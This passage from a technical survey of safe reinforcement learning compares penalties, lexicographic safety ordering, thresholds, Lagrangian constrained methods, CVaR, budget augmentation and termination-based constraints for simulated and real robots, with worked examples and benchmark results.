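Suppose that number is 20 and an ordinary step carries a penalty of 0.1. The penalty is then 2 for a step through an undesirable region and 40 for a step through a forbidden one. The penalty for ending the trip in the wrong place is 40 or 800, depending on how bad the place is. A 20-step detour through neutral ground has a total penalty of 2, the same as one step through the undesirable region. The shortcut also needs at least one more step to reach the goal, so the detour has the lower total penalty. Likewise, the total penalty for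 20 undesirable steps is no more than the penalty for one forbidden step.

This ranking fails when the robot's moves have random outcomes. If the robot has a 1% chance of slipping into the undesirable region for one step while passing beside it, the expected penalty is only 0.02. The robot would not take one extra step, with its penalty of 0.1, to avoid that risk. For the forbidden region, the expected penalty is 0.4, which justifies a detour of fewer than four extra steps instead of 20. Leahy and colleagues say that users can relax the deterministic assumption in practice, but their proofs depend on it. The heavy penalties also made training harder, so the team added them only after the robot had learned to reach its goals.

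### Safety first, score second

The penalty ladder imitates a *lexicographic* order, which works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letters matter only if the first letters are the same. Applied to safety, this means ranking options by their probability of avoiding a violation and using the score only to break ties.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, derive this order from an axiom that they call Safety First. Let *o*† be the unsafe outcome, and let *p* and *q* be any two prospects that are certain to be safe. The axiom states that for every ε above zero,

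$$\varepsilon\, o^{\dagger} + (1-\varepsilon)\, p \prec q$$

In words, even the smallest chance of the unsafe outcome makes a prospect worse than every safe one. Let α and β now be the probabilities of staying safe under two choices, and let *p* and *q* describe what happens if they do stay safe. The axiom, together with standard assumptions about consistent preferences, gives the rule

$$[\alpha, p] \succsim [\beta, q] \iff \alpha > \beta \ \text{ or } \ (\alpha = \beta \text{ and } p \succsim q)$$

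where ≿ means "is at least as good as". For the risky act, the probability of staying safe is 1 − ε, and for the safe act it is 1. The safe act wins at every positive ε, whatever the values of G and S.

A single expected score cannot express this order. An expected score requires *continuity*, meaning that for any three outcomes ranked from best to worst, some mixture of the best and worst must be exactly as good as the middle one. With a penalty of M, the risky and safe acts are equally good at ε = (G − S)/(G + M), which is above zero for every finite M. Under Safety First, no such point exists, because the risky act is worse at any positive ε and better at zero. Shakerinava and colleagues therefore use two numbers, one for safety and one for the score, and compare safety before score. They also note that a simpler single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed, which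 fits the results on finite penalties.

With lexicographic ordering, the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty or estimate the largest gain. If every act is risky, the rule still selects the least risky one, whereas a limit of zero would exclude them all. In the cases that Shakerinava and colleagues analyse, a single policy without random choices is optimal from every starting state. Under a limit on expected cost, the best policy may have to randomise, as in the 10% example, and may depend on where the system starts.

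In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse, Hammond and colleagues turned the order into training algorithms. One version learns a separate estimate of future reward for each objective. At every decision, it keeps only the actions whose safety estimate is within a small tolerance of the best, then picks the one with the highest score. They proved that this method converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under certain conditions. One is that the tolerance must be smaller than the smallest gap between the true values of any two actions, but designers generally can't know that gap in advance. The guarantee covers only the final policy, so the system may still cause violations while it learns.

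The main objection is that a tiny difference in safety overrides any difference in score. Suppose the delivery robot has three routes:

| Route | Chance of no violation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 99.995% | 1 |
| B | 99.992% | 100 |
| C | 99.8% | 1,000 |

Under the strict order, the robot chooses A, giving up 99 points to avoid three extra violations in 100,000 trips. In a real environment, almost every choice changes the risk slightly, so exact ties are rare and the score hardly ever affects the choice. If staying in the depot is the safest option, the robot will never deliver a parcel. Estimation errors make this worse, since a few chance violations in a simulation can reverse the order of A and B. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that the order suits only objectives that nobody may trade against each other, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

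### Thresholds and slack

A threshold answers this objection by treating everything above a chosen level of safety as equally safe. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, define the comparison by clipping each priority at its threshold. With one safety objective, let σ be the probability of no violation, *J* the expected score and θ the threshold. Policy 1 is better than policy 2 if

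$$\min(\sigma_1, \theta) > \min(\sigma_2, \theta)$$

or if the two clipped values are equal and $J_1 > J_2$. With θ at 99.99%, routes A and B both count as 99.99% safe, so the robot chooses B for its higher score. Route C falls below the threshold and loses, even though its score is ten times as high as B's. If bad weather pushes all three routes below 99.99%, the robot chooses the safest.

Another option is *slack*, which sets the standard relative to the best available policy. In Tercan and Prabhu's example, a traveller with a threshold must arrive within 30 minutes, while one with slack accepts a journey up to 20% slower than the fastest possible. Slack is useful when nobody knows in advance how safe a system can be. But if the safest available route has a 5% chance of a violation, slack still permits slightly riskier routes, while a threshold of 99.99% for avoiding violations would require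 the safest one.

Slack can also accumulate over a long task. When the method of Skalse and colleagues allows a small slack at each decision, the final policy's loss on the first objective can be as large as that slack divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, the loss can reach 100 times the slack allowed at each decision.

Thresholds also make learning harder. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from the rewards that follow it, has no guarantee of finding the best policy under a thresholded order. A traveller with 20 minutes left on a 30-minute limit should choose differently from one with five minutes left at the same crossroads, but an estimate based only on location is the same for both. Tercan and Prabhu found that existing versions of Q-learning failed on a common type of task, in which the first priority is to reach a goal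 and the others concern the route taken. Their method instead adjusts the policy directly, improving the most important objective that is still below its threshold while trying to preserve those above it.

A threshold also allows some of the gambling that the strict order ruled out. At 99.99%, the robot may accept any risk up to one violation in 10,000 trips for even a slightly higher score. The rule is then no longer absolute by the exchange test, although no score can justify a risk above the limit while a policy within it is available. When one is available, the thresholded order chooses the same policy as a constraint that limits the probability of a violation to 0.01%.

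## Simulated robots with a limit on average cost

To limit violations rather than price them, a designer has to count them separately from the reward. In a constrained Markov decision process, every step *t* of an episode therefore produces both a reward $r_t$ and a cost $c_t$. With *d* as the limit on expected cost, the problem is:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c_t\right] \le d$$

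The standard reference on constrained Markov decision processes is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. If a violation has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, the expected cost is the probability of a violation. For simulated robots, the cost is usually 1 for every step in which the robot does something unsafe, so the limit *d* is the average number of unsafe steps allowed per episode.

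Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue for keeping reward and cost separate. A designer who puts the cost into the reward has to guess a weight and learns only after training how much harm that weight permits, whereas a designer who sets *d* chooses the permitted harm directly. A cost for striking a human also stays useful when the robot gets a new task. Critics object that somebody still has to define the cost correctly, so constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want. Ray and colleagues reply that developers can learn cost functions from human judgements, just as they learn reward functions.

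### A weight that training adjusts

The most common methods turn the constrained problem back into an ordinary one with the help of a Lagrange multiplier, λ. They combine the expected reward $J_r$ and the expected cost $J_C$ into a single quantity, the *Lagrangian*:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)$$

Training changes the policy to raise this quantity and changes λ to lower it, with λ never below zero. If the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and raising λ makes the policy look worse and worse. If the policy is below the limit, the lowest value comes from setting λ to zero, and only the reward counts. In practice, the algorithm repeats three steps:

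1. Run the current policy for some episodes and measure its average cost.
2. Improve the policy, using $r - \lambda c$ as the reward for each step.
3. Update the multiplier with $\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C - d))$, where α sets the size of the change.

Suppose the limit is 25, α is 0.01 and λ starts at 0.

| Round | Average cost | Cost minus limit | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
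| 1 | 60 | +35 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 45 | +20 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 30 | +5 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 20 | −5 | 0.55 |

After round 3, each unsafe step lowers the reward by 0.60, so the robot still takes an unsafe step if doing so gains it more than 0.60. At any moment, the cost therefore works as a soft penalty. But the penalty grows as long as the average cost is above the limit, so the designer doesn't have to find the right size in advance.

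Finding the right weight for a cost by hand can be hard. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) showed this with a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. The ant earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred a cost for being outside a safe zone narrower than the circle. With a fixed weight of 1 on the cost, it pursued the reward and incurred massive costs. With a weight of 5, it kept the cost low but never learned to earn any reward.

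An adjustable multiplier reacts late. In the same task, the average cost stayed near the limit until the ant learned to run, after about 350 updates. The cost then rose sharply because the multiplier was still too low for a robot that could run. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept a simpler robot within the limit, but could cut its reward substantially.

### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training to respect the limit, not only the final one. Their method, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), chooses each new policy by solving a small problem of its own. It maximises the estimated gain in reward under two conditions:

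- The estimated cost of the new policy is at most *d*.
- The new policy differs from the old one by at most δ, measured by the KL divergence between their choices of action.

The estimates come from episodes that the robot ran with the old policy, so they are reliable only for policies close to it. CPO calculates the multiplier from scratch at each update instead of adjusting the previous one. If no nearby policy meets the limit, the update ignores the reward and only reduces the cost.

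Since the estimates can be wrong, a new policy may still exceed the limit. Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how far:

$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $J_C$ is the discounted cost, γ is the discount factor, and ε is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, from taking the new policy's action instead of the old one's. With δ at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, the extra term is 1,400 × ε. If a robot incurs a cost of at most 1 per step, its discounted total cannot exceed 100. With a limit of 25, the bound rises above 100 once ε is above about 0.05, and so guarantees nothing.

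The experiments were more encouraging than the bound. CPO brought the average cost almost directly to the limit in every task, while a Lagrangian method repeatedly overshot or undershot it. In most tasks, CPO was helped by an additional cost for states from which the robot was likely to enter an unsafe area soon.

### Safety Gym

Two years later, CPO did much worse in a larger comparison. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), built by Ray and colleagues, is a set of simulated environments in which a robot has to complete a task in a cluttered space. There are three robots: Point, which moves on a flat plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. The task is to reach a series of goals, press the right buttons or push a box to a target. Depending on the environment, the robot incurs a cost of 1 for any step in which it enters a hazardous area, presses a wrong button, or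 touches a fragile vase, a pillar or a moving object.

With two levels of difficulty, this made 18 environments with constraints. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps and the limit was an average cost of 25 per episode, so a robot could spend 2.5% of its time acting unsafely. Ray and colleagues compared two standard algorithms that ignore the cost, PPO and TRPO, with Lagrangian versions of both and with CPO. The table gives averages over all 18 environments as multiples of PPO's result. "Excess cost" is the cost above the limit at the end of training, and the last column is all cost incurred during training.

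| Algorithm | Reward | Excess cost | Cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

The Lagrangian methods removed 97% to 98% of the excess cost but lost two thirds or more of the reward. The loss depended on the robot. TRPO-Lagrangian kept 57% of PPO's reward with Point but only 5% with Doggo, because the constrained methods struggled to learn to walk safely. CPO exceeded the limit in nearly every environment. Ray and colleagues, who included CPO's first author, noted that this contradicted the 2017 result. They attributed the difference to approximation errors in environments that were probably harder, and they had also left out the additional cost for states close to danger. They tuned all the algorithms by hand and did not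 claim to have found the best settings for any.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Later methods score much higher on a successor, Safety Gymnasium (2023), which kept the limit of 25 in its evaluations. Some of these methods adjust the multiplier more smoothly, using techniques from control engineering, and others end the episode when a robot exceeds its limit.

### When no fixed weight works

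A Lagrangian method searches for a suitable weight, but a designer cannot always keep that weight and train with an ordinary reward from then on. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example in which doing so fails.

A robot has a base and two areas to monitor. From the base it must go to one of the areas, and from an area it can stay for another step or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each area and as much of the remaining time as possible at the base. If the robot chooses each move based only on its current location, the best policy is to toss a fair coin at every step, so that it spends a third of its time in each location.

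Now suppose the robot instead earns 1 point for each step at the base, $\lambda_1$ for each step in area 1 and $\lambda_2$ for each step in area 2. There are three possibilities:

- If both weights are below 1, the robot earns most by returning to the base at once, so it spends half its time there. That leaves too little time for the two areas.
- If the larger weight is above 1, the robot earns most by staying in that area forever.
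- If both weights are exactly 1, every location pays the same. All policies then earn the same reward, and training has no reason to choose the coin toss.

When only one weight is above 1 or the two are unequal, the larger one determines which area the robot chooses. If they are tied above 1, both areas are equally good. No pair of weights makes the coin toss the only best policy, because an ordinary reward always has at least one best policy that never randomises. A constrained problem, by contrast, may require randomness, as in the 10% example from Massiani and colleagues.

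A Lagrangian method doesn't settle on the coin toss either. Its multipliers rise and fall around 1, and the policy switches between never staying in an area and always staying. The switching meets both requirements on average over time, but neither policy meets both, so an engineer who stops training and installs the current policy gets one that violates a requirement.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by giving the policy the multipliers as an input and continuing to update them after training. The multiplier for an area grows while the robot neglects that area, until the robot goes there, so the multipliers record unmet requirements. They proved that, under certain conditions, the robot meets every requirement in the long run with probability one and earns close to the best possible reward. One condition is that some policy can meet all the requirements with room to spare. In a test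 with four areas, which required 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the robot's time, all 100 runs met the requirements.

If the multiplier tracks harm instead of time, however, this method lets the robot offset earlier harm with later caution. After exceeding its limit, the robot behaves carefully until the average recovers, which makes sense for patrols but not for injuries. Al Ozaibi, Toquebiau and colleagues (2026) point out another risk of changing weights during operation in *Learning Feasible Scalarizations in Constrained Markov Decision Processes Using a Stochastic Meta-Policy*. The robot may reach states that it rarely or never visited under one set of weights, and a policy that was safe on average elsewhere may not be safe there.

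### What an average permits

A policy that meets an average limit exactly can still be dangerous. Suppose a robot completes 39 episodes without an unsafe step and spends all 1,000 steps of the 40th in a hazardous area. Its average cost is 1,000/40 = 25, which is within Safety Gym's limit. (The same can happen in language models, where many harmless answers can offset a harmful one.) The cost also counts every unsafe step equally, so avoiding vases can make up for entering hazardous areas.

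In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) measured how often this kind of offsetting happens. They trained a simulated car to reach goals in Safety Gymnasium with a limit of 25 on average cost. The policy met the limit, with an average cost of 24.4, but 36% of episodes exceeded 25. Those episodes averaged 46, and the rest averaged about 12.

Violations during training are a separate problem. In Safety Gym, the Lagrangian methods still incurred about a quarter of PPO's total cost during training. Ray and colleagues explain that standard methods that learn only from fresh experience must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. These events are harmless in a simulator but would cause damage with a physical robot.

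### Limits on bad episodes

Instead of limiting the average cost, a designer can use a *chance constraint*, which limits the share of episodes whose cost exceeds a certain level. Another option is to limit the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the average cost of the worst episodes, for example the worst 5%. The strictest option is to limit the cost of every episode. The table applies these rules to the robot that had 39 clean episodes and one episode with a cost of 1,000.

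| Limit | Result for the robot | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 25 | 25 | Yes |
| At most 5% of episodes above 25 | 2.5% | Yes |
| Average of the worst 5% at most 25 | 500 | No |
| Every episode at most 25 | 1,000 in one episode | No |

The chance constraint permits the catastrophe because it counts bad episodes regardless of severity. CVaR accounts for severity, but a clean episode within the worst 5% can still offset a bad one.

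Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, developed a method for limiting every episode. It treats the limit as a budget and shows the policy how much of it remains. Without discounting, the remaining budget *z* starts at *d* and falls with each cost:

$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = z_t - c_t$$

The policy receives the ordinary reward while *z* is zero or more. Once *z* is negative, a large penalty, −*n*, replaces the reward at every step. Since costs are never negative, the robot cannot regain any budget it has spent.

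Suppose a robot with a budget of 25 unsafe steps has already taken 20. The policy receives the remaining budget of five as an input, so it can take a wider detour around the next hazard. A standard Lagrangian policy depends only on the robot's current situation, so it would act the same way after 500 unsafe steps as after none. The budget input also lets the same policy work with different budgets. Designers can combine the method with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

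With an infinite penalty, the best policy stays within the budget with probability one, if any policy can. Computers need a finite penalty *n*, however, and with any finite penalty the policy may still risk exceeding the budget. Sootla and colleagues proved that the solution's value approaches that of the infinite case as *n* grows, but their proof does not show how large *n* must be. The budget also permits violations until it runs out. The first unsafe step triggers the penalty only when the budget is zero, and the penalty then works much like the negative floor after a veto.

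Other researchers have changed the penalty. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) also lets the policy see the accumulated cost, but adapts the penalties to chance constraints and to limits on average cost or CVaR. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) replaces the infinite penalty with a bounded one, which makes it possible to prove limits on total violations and lost reward during learning.

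### Counting only the excess

Moghimi and Ávila Pires keep the Lagrange multiplier but change what it responds to. If *C* is the total cost of an episode and *b* is the budget, their *utility constraint* is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(C - b,\ 0)\right] \le 0$$

With a budget of 25, an episode with a cost of 60 adds 35 to the excess. An episode with no cost adds 0, whereas under an average limit it would contribute −25 and offset part of that 35. The average excess can be zero only if practically no episode goes over budget, so requiring it to be zero is in theory as strict as Sauté RL. In practice, the researchers allow a small tolerance. Without it, the multiplier could never fall, because the excess is never negative.

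Their method, UCP, also gives the policy the remaining budget and predicts the whole range of possible costs instead of only their average. Each training episode starts with a randomly chosen budget. The table compares UCP with variants on the car task, all with a budget of 25.

| Variant | Reward | Average cost | Episodes over 25 | Average cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average limit, policy doesn't see the budget | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |
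| Average limit, random budgets | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Limit on excess, random budgets (UCP) | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Limit on excess, one fixed budget | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

Comparing the two variants with random budgets isolates the effect of the constraint. Counting only the excess lowered the reward by 2% and cut the share of episodes over budget from 36.4% to 9.4%. The average excess per episode fell from about 7.6 to 0.6. Training for one fixed budget nearly eliminated the overruns but lowered the reward more.

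The researchers also compared UCP with existing methods in 22 Safety Gymnasium tasks. The baselines included ordinary Lagrangian methods, versions with smoother multiplier updates, Sauté RL and early termination. UCP matched or beat them in all six speed tasks and beat them by a large margin in all 16 navigation tasks. Not all of this lead comes from the new constraint. On the car task, the variant with an ordinary average limit, in the first row, earned more reward than UCP and also met the benchmark's limit. That variant shares the rest of UCP's design, and Moghimi and Ávila Pires acknowledge that this shared design gives UCP an advantage over the baselines.

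They also tested separate limits for different kinds of harm, with a multiplier for each, in a harder version of the car task. Raising only the limit for hazardous areas increased the car's cost there from 2.66 to 5.89, while the costs for touching and moving vases hardly changed. Separate limits thus prevent the car from offsetting more harm of one kind with less of another. But when all the limits were zero, the car still violated them, with a total cost of 4.3 per episode, and earned practically no reward.

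### The best moment and the worst moment

All the methods so far add up costs over an episode. Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, instead judge an episode by its best moment for the task and its worst moment for safety. Let *r* be positive when the robot is at its goal, and let *q* be positive when it is clear of every hazard. The value of an episode is

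$$V = \min\left\{\max_t r(s_t),\ \min_t q(s_t)\right\}$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step *t*. If the robot reaches its goal with *r* = 5 but at one point enters a hazard with *q* = −2, the value is −2. Neither a higher reward at the goal nor any number of safe steps can raise it. The value is positive only if the robot reaches the goal at some point and never enters a hazard, before or afterwards.

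To learn this value, the method first estimates how safe the robot can remain from each state. It then credits the robot for reaching a goal only up to that level of safety. In one test, a simulated F-16 fighter jet had to enter a target airspace without crashing afterwards. Under this rule, entering the airspace on a course that makes a crash unavoidable counts as a failure. Sharpless and colleagues report that, with little or no tuning, their algorithm succeeded more often than Lagrangian baselines across a range of tasks and was safer and faster.

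The theory assumes a deterministic system, so it does not cover random outcomes. The formula also rewards reaching a goal only once, so it cannot express a task such as delivering as many parcels as possible. Nor does it always rank safe routes above unsafe ones when no route is both safe and successful. A robot that stays clear of hazards but misses its goal, with a best *r* of −2, has a value of −2. One that reaches the goal through the edge of a hazard, with a worst *q* of −1, has a value of −1, so the formula ranks the unsafe route higher.

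## Walking robots and spacecraft: violations that cut off future reward

Robot engineers often end a simulated episode when the robot falls over, so that it earns no more reward. *CaT* (Constraints as Terminations; Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) extended this practice to every kind of constraint on a walking robot. Each violation carries a probability of losing all reward from that step onwards. The method needs no Lagrange multiplier during training and no penalty in points set by the designer.

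### How a violation cancels later reward

Let $\delta_t$, between 0 and 1, be the probability that a violation at step *t* terminates the reward. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \left(\prod_{k=0}^{t} (1-\delta_k)\right) r_t\right]$$

The product is the probability that the reward has not been cut off up to and including step *t*. The algorithm multiplies the rewards by this probability, which gives the same average as deciding at random at each violation whether to cut off future reward. The simulated robot keeps moving.

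The worst current violation determines the termination probability:

$$\delta = \max_i \; p_i^{\max} \, \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\, 0,\, 1\right)$$

Here $c_i^+$ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit *i*, and $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest recent violations of that limit. Dividing $c_i^+$ by $c_i^{\max}$ and capping the result at 1 puts forces, speeds and angles on a common scale. The designer chooses $p_i^{\max}$, the highest termination probability that constraint *i* can produce. It is 1 for a hard constraint and lower for a soft one.

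Suppose a joint has a torque limit of 3 newton metres, the robot applies 3.6, and the largest recent violation was about 1.2. The current violation of 0.6 is half of that, so a soft constraint with a maximum termination probability of 0.25 gives a probability of 0.125. From this step on, all reward counts for only 87.5% of its value. If the violation lasts for ten steps, a fifth of a second on this robot, later reward counts for only 26% of its value.

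Only the largest violation counts, so a second one with a probability of 0.1 leaves the total at 0.125, whereas adding the two would give 0.225. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the study of spacecraft control, points out that this lets designers add constraints without retuning the others. But a robot that is already violating one limit can also violate others to a lesser degree without raising the total.

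The reward lost to a violation depends on how much reward lies ahead. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that earns 1 point per step has 100 discounted points ahead of it, so the torque violation loses it 12.5 points. At 10 points per step it would lose 125, so raising the reward doesn't make violations more attractive, whereas with a fixed penalty it would. However, a shortcut that gains more than the violation loses still increases total reward, so a soft constraint here remains a soft penalty by the exchange test.

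A hard constraint vetoes all reward after δ reaches 1, but the robot keeps whatever it earned before the violation. The constraint is slightly more lenient than its name suggests, because δ reaches 1 only if the violation is at least as large as the running maximum. A violation half that size forfeits half of the later reward. As violations become rare, the running maximum shrinks, and even small violations then cancel nearly all later reward. Like other vetoes, this one still lets the robot risk violations that are unlikely to happen.

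### Tests on a four-legged robot

Chane-Sane and colleagues trained policies in simulation and then ran them on Solo-12, a light four-legged robot. They imposed more than 60 constraints. The hard constraints prohibited base or knee collisions and excessive foot forces. The rest, including torque limits and style rules such as keeping the body level, were soft.

On flat ground in simulation, the method earned an average reward of 683 and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. A rival method that adds penalties to the training objective earned 593 and exceeded the limit 8% of the time. The table averages 160 attempts per version. The real robot then faced an obstacle course with a slope, a platform about as high as its body, and stairs, which it climbed both forwards and sideways.

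| Version | Obstacles crossed | Time over torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Following the speed command earns reward | 79.4% | 0.5% |
| Following the speed command is a constraint | 90.6% | 1.7% |
| As in the first row, with style rules active on obstacles too | 34.4% | 3.7% |

The first version often would not take the stairs sideways and succeeded in only 42.5% of attempts. When failing to follow the command also counted as a violation, success rose to 85%, but the robot exceeded the torque limit more often. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that this version explored unsafe behaviour more readily. One reason may be that the formula takes the maximum violation, so a torque violation adds nothing while the robot is violating the speed command more severely.

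In the last row, a rule conflicts with the task. A robot cannot climb a platform while keeping its body level, so the first two versions applied the style rules only on flat ground.

### Why the robot needs room to fail

Two stricter versions earned no reward. One cancelled all future reward after any violation, and the other set the maximum probability to 1 for all constraints. An untrained robot always violates some constraint, so Chane-Sane and colleagues suspect that it never received any reward to learn from.

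Under strict termination, the robot also learns nothing about recovery. Suppose it stumbles and exceeds a limit by 1.2, then by 0.6, then not at all. If any violation cancels all later reward, recovering is worth no more than continuing to stumble. With a soft constraint, the termination probability falls from 0.25 to 0.125 to 0, so each correction preserves more of the later reward. Chane-Sane and colleagues raised the maximum termination probability for soft constraints from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so the robot could explore freely at first but lost more future reward for violations once it could walk.

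This answers the objection that termination stops exploration, but soft constraints stay lenient even at the end of training.

### When cancelling a loss pays

Like the simple veto, which can raise a negative score to 0, the formula can make a negative score higher. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) noticed this while training a simulated four-legged robot with an arm to work on the Moon (*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*). Engineers usually discourage waste with negative terms, such as deductions for energy use.

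Suppose a robot earns 1 point for the task in one step and loses 3 for energy, for a total of −2. If it also violates a hard constraint, the step scores 0, so the violation gains it 2 points. Violating a soft constraint with δ = 0.25 raises the score from −2 to −1.5, a gain of half a point.

Termination affects later steps as well. If the next nine steps would also score −2 each, a full cancellation avoids a loss of 20 points (ignoring discounting). If they would earn 50 in total, the violation loses a net 48. A violation therefore increases the total reward only if the rewards from the current step onward add up to less than zero.

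Negative reward terms weaken the punishment for a violation even when the total reward is positive. If a step earns 5 points for the task and −3 for energy, a δ of 0.25 lowers its score from 2 to 1.5. The robot loses 1.25 points of task reward but recovers 0.75 points of the energy penalty. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues point out that a robot uses the most energy, and so recovers the most penalty, when its joints turn fast and push hard, which is also when it violates limits on speed and torque.

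Their repair is to make every term positive. Instead of deducting points for an undesirable quantity ψ, the reward includes a bonus that shrinks as ψ grows:

$$\exp(-\psi/\mu)$$

where μ sets how quickly the bonus shrinks. With ψ at 3 and μ at 1, the bonus is 0.05. The step in the first example then scores 1.05, and cancelling it loses 1.05. No violation can raise the reward by cancelling a loss, since there are no losses left to cancel.

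The original method avoided the problem by assuming that rewards are never negative, but its paper did not discuss what this means for penalties. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), which applied the method to a two-legged robot, also defines the reward as non-negative.

Positive terms also have drawbacks. Energy use can now lower the reward by no more than the full bonus, so once the bonus is nearly gone, using more energy hardly changes the reward. A robot that stands still also collects bonuses for saving energy and moving smoothly. The lunar reward limits this by weighting the task at 5 and all the other terms together at 1.55. When a violation cancels a step's reward completely, the step scores 0 however much energy the robot uses, with or without the repair.

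Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues tested the trained policy on 5,000 simulated robots for ten seconds each. The robots brought the arm to within 3.2 cm of its target on average and never violated a hard constraint. The table shows how long they spent over some of the soft limits, compared with robots using a policy trained without soft constraints.

| Soft limit | With soft constraints | Without |
|---|---|---|
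| Knee torque | 0.006% | 13.92% |
| Foot slipping | 2.52% | 4.27% |
| Joint position | 6.45% | 38.60% |
| Body speed | 11.58% | 22.66% |

The speed limit is an example of a soft constraint that a robot will break to complete its task. At the permitted 0.25 metres per second, a robot covers 2.5 metres in a ten-second episode, exactly the distance to the farthest targets. To reach them, it has to walk at the limit for the whole episode or exceed it.

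These results show that the constraints changed the robot's behaviour, but they provide little evidence about whether using positive rewards helped. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues did not train a version with ordinary penalties for comparison, so the case for positive rewards depends on the algebra.

### What a cancelled reward is worth

The lunar robot's problem is an instance of a general rule. Cancelling future reward deters a violation only if that reward would have been greater than whatever replaces it. The replacement is usually 0, so cancellation penalizes a violation when the remaining reward would have been positive but creates an incentive to commit one when it would have been negative.

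Designers often deduct points for each step to encourage speed, but this can make ending the episode early score higher than finishing the task. For example, a delivery robot that loses 1 point per step and is 50 steps from its destination scores −50 by driving there. If entering a forbidden zone immediately ends the episode with a score of 0, the robot learns to head for the zone.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves a version of this for an idealised agent that knows its environment and always chooses the best action. The agent avoids actions that are certain to terminate it if all rewards are non-negative, and seeks them if all rewards are negative. Shifting the whole range of rewards reverses the behaviour because the value of termination stays at 0. That zero comes from treating termination as the agent's death. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial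 Intelligence* (2025) questions this interpretation and proposes treating the end of the sequence as ignorance about what follows.

A designer can correct the comparison by adding a constant to every step. With 2 extra points per step, the drive to the destination scores +50 and termination still scores 0. In an ordinary task of fixed length, such a constant changes nothing, because every policy receives the same total. With termination, it pays only while the reward survives. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, express this as

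$$J(r + \kappa) = J(r) + \kappa \, P(\text{survival})$$

where *J* is the average reward after cancellations and discounting, κ is the constant, and *P*(survival) is the probability that the reward has survived up to a randomly chosen step. The constant thus has the same effect as a fixed Lagrange multiplier on survival, and a larger one favours safer policies.

To minimise an effort *f* between 0 and 1, a designer might use either −*f* or 1 − *f* as the reward. The two are equivalent in ordinary discounted training without termination, but when violations cancel reward, only 1 − *f* makes survival worthwhile. Milosevic and colleagues used 1 − *f* to train a simulated human body with 90 muscles to walk and did not need to adjust a multiplier. Their guarantee covers survival averaged over time, so it does not rule out violations at any particular moment.

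The constant has a side effect if reaching the destination ends the episode. The delivery robot now gains 1 point per step, so a detour of 80 steps scores more than the direct route of 50. Lowering the value of termination after a violation avoids this. If no step can score below −2 and the discount factor is 0.99, the remaining reward is at least −200, so a final reward below −200 always makes termination the worse choice. The designer can also cancel only the positive terms and keep the penalties, much like the one-sided veto for image models.

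*LOCU* (2026), a method for training with several constraints, instead continues the episode after a simulated walking robot falls. The simulator freezes the robot and holds its reward fixed until the episode's scheduled end. This is meant to keep early endings from distorting the measurement of violations, but it also prevents a robot with a negative reward from avoiding further losses by falling.

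### One scale for two phases

The running maximum causes a separate problem when a task has several phases. In *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, a simulated spacecraft approaches a tumbling piece of debris, presses its two arms against opposite faces and stops the rotation. It approaches at about 0.1 metres per second, but its body should drift no faster than 0.01 metres per second while it is pressing.

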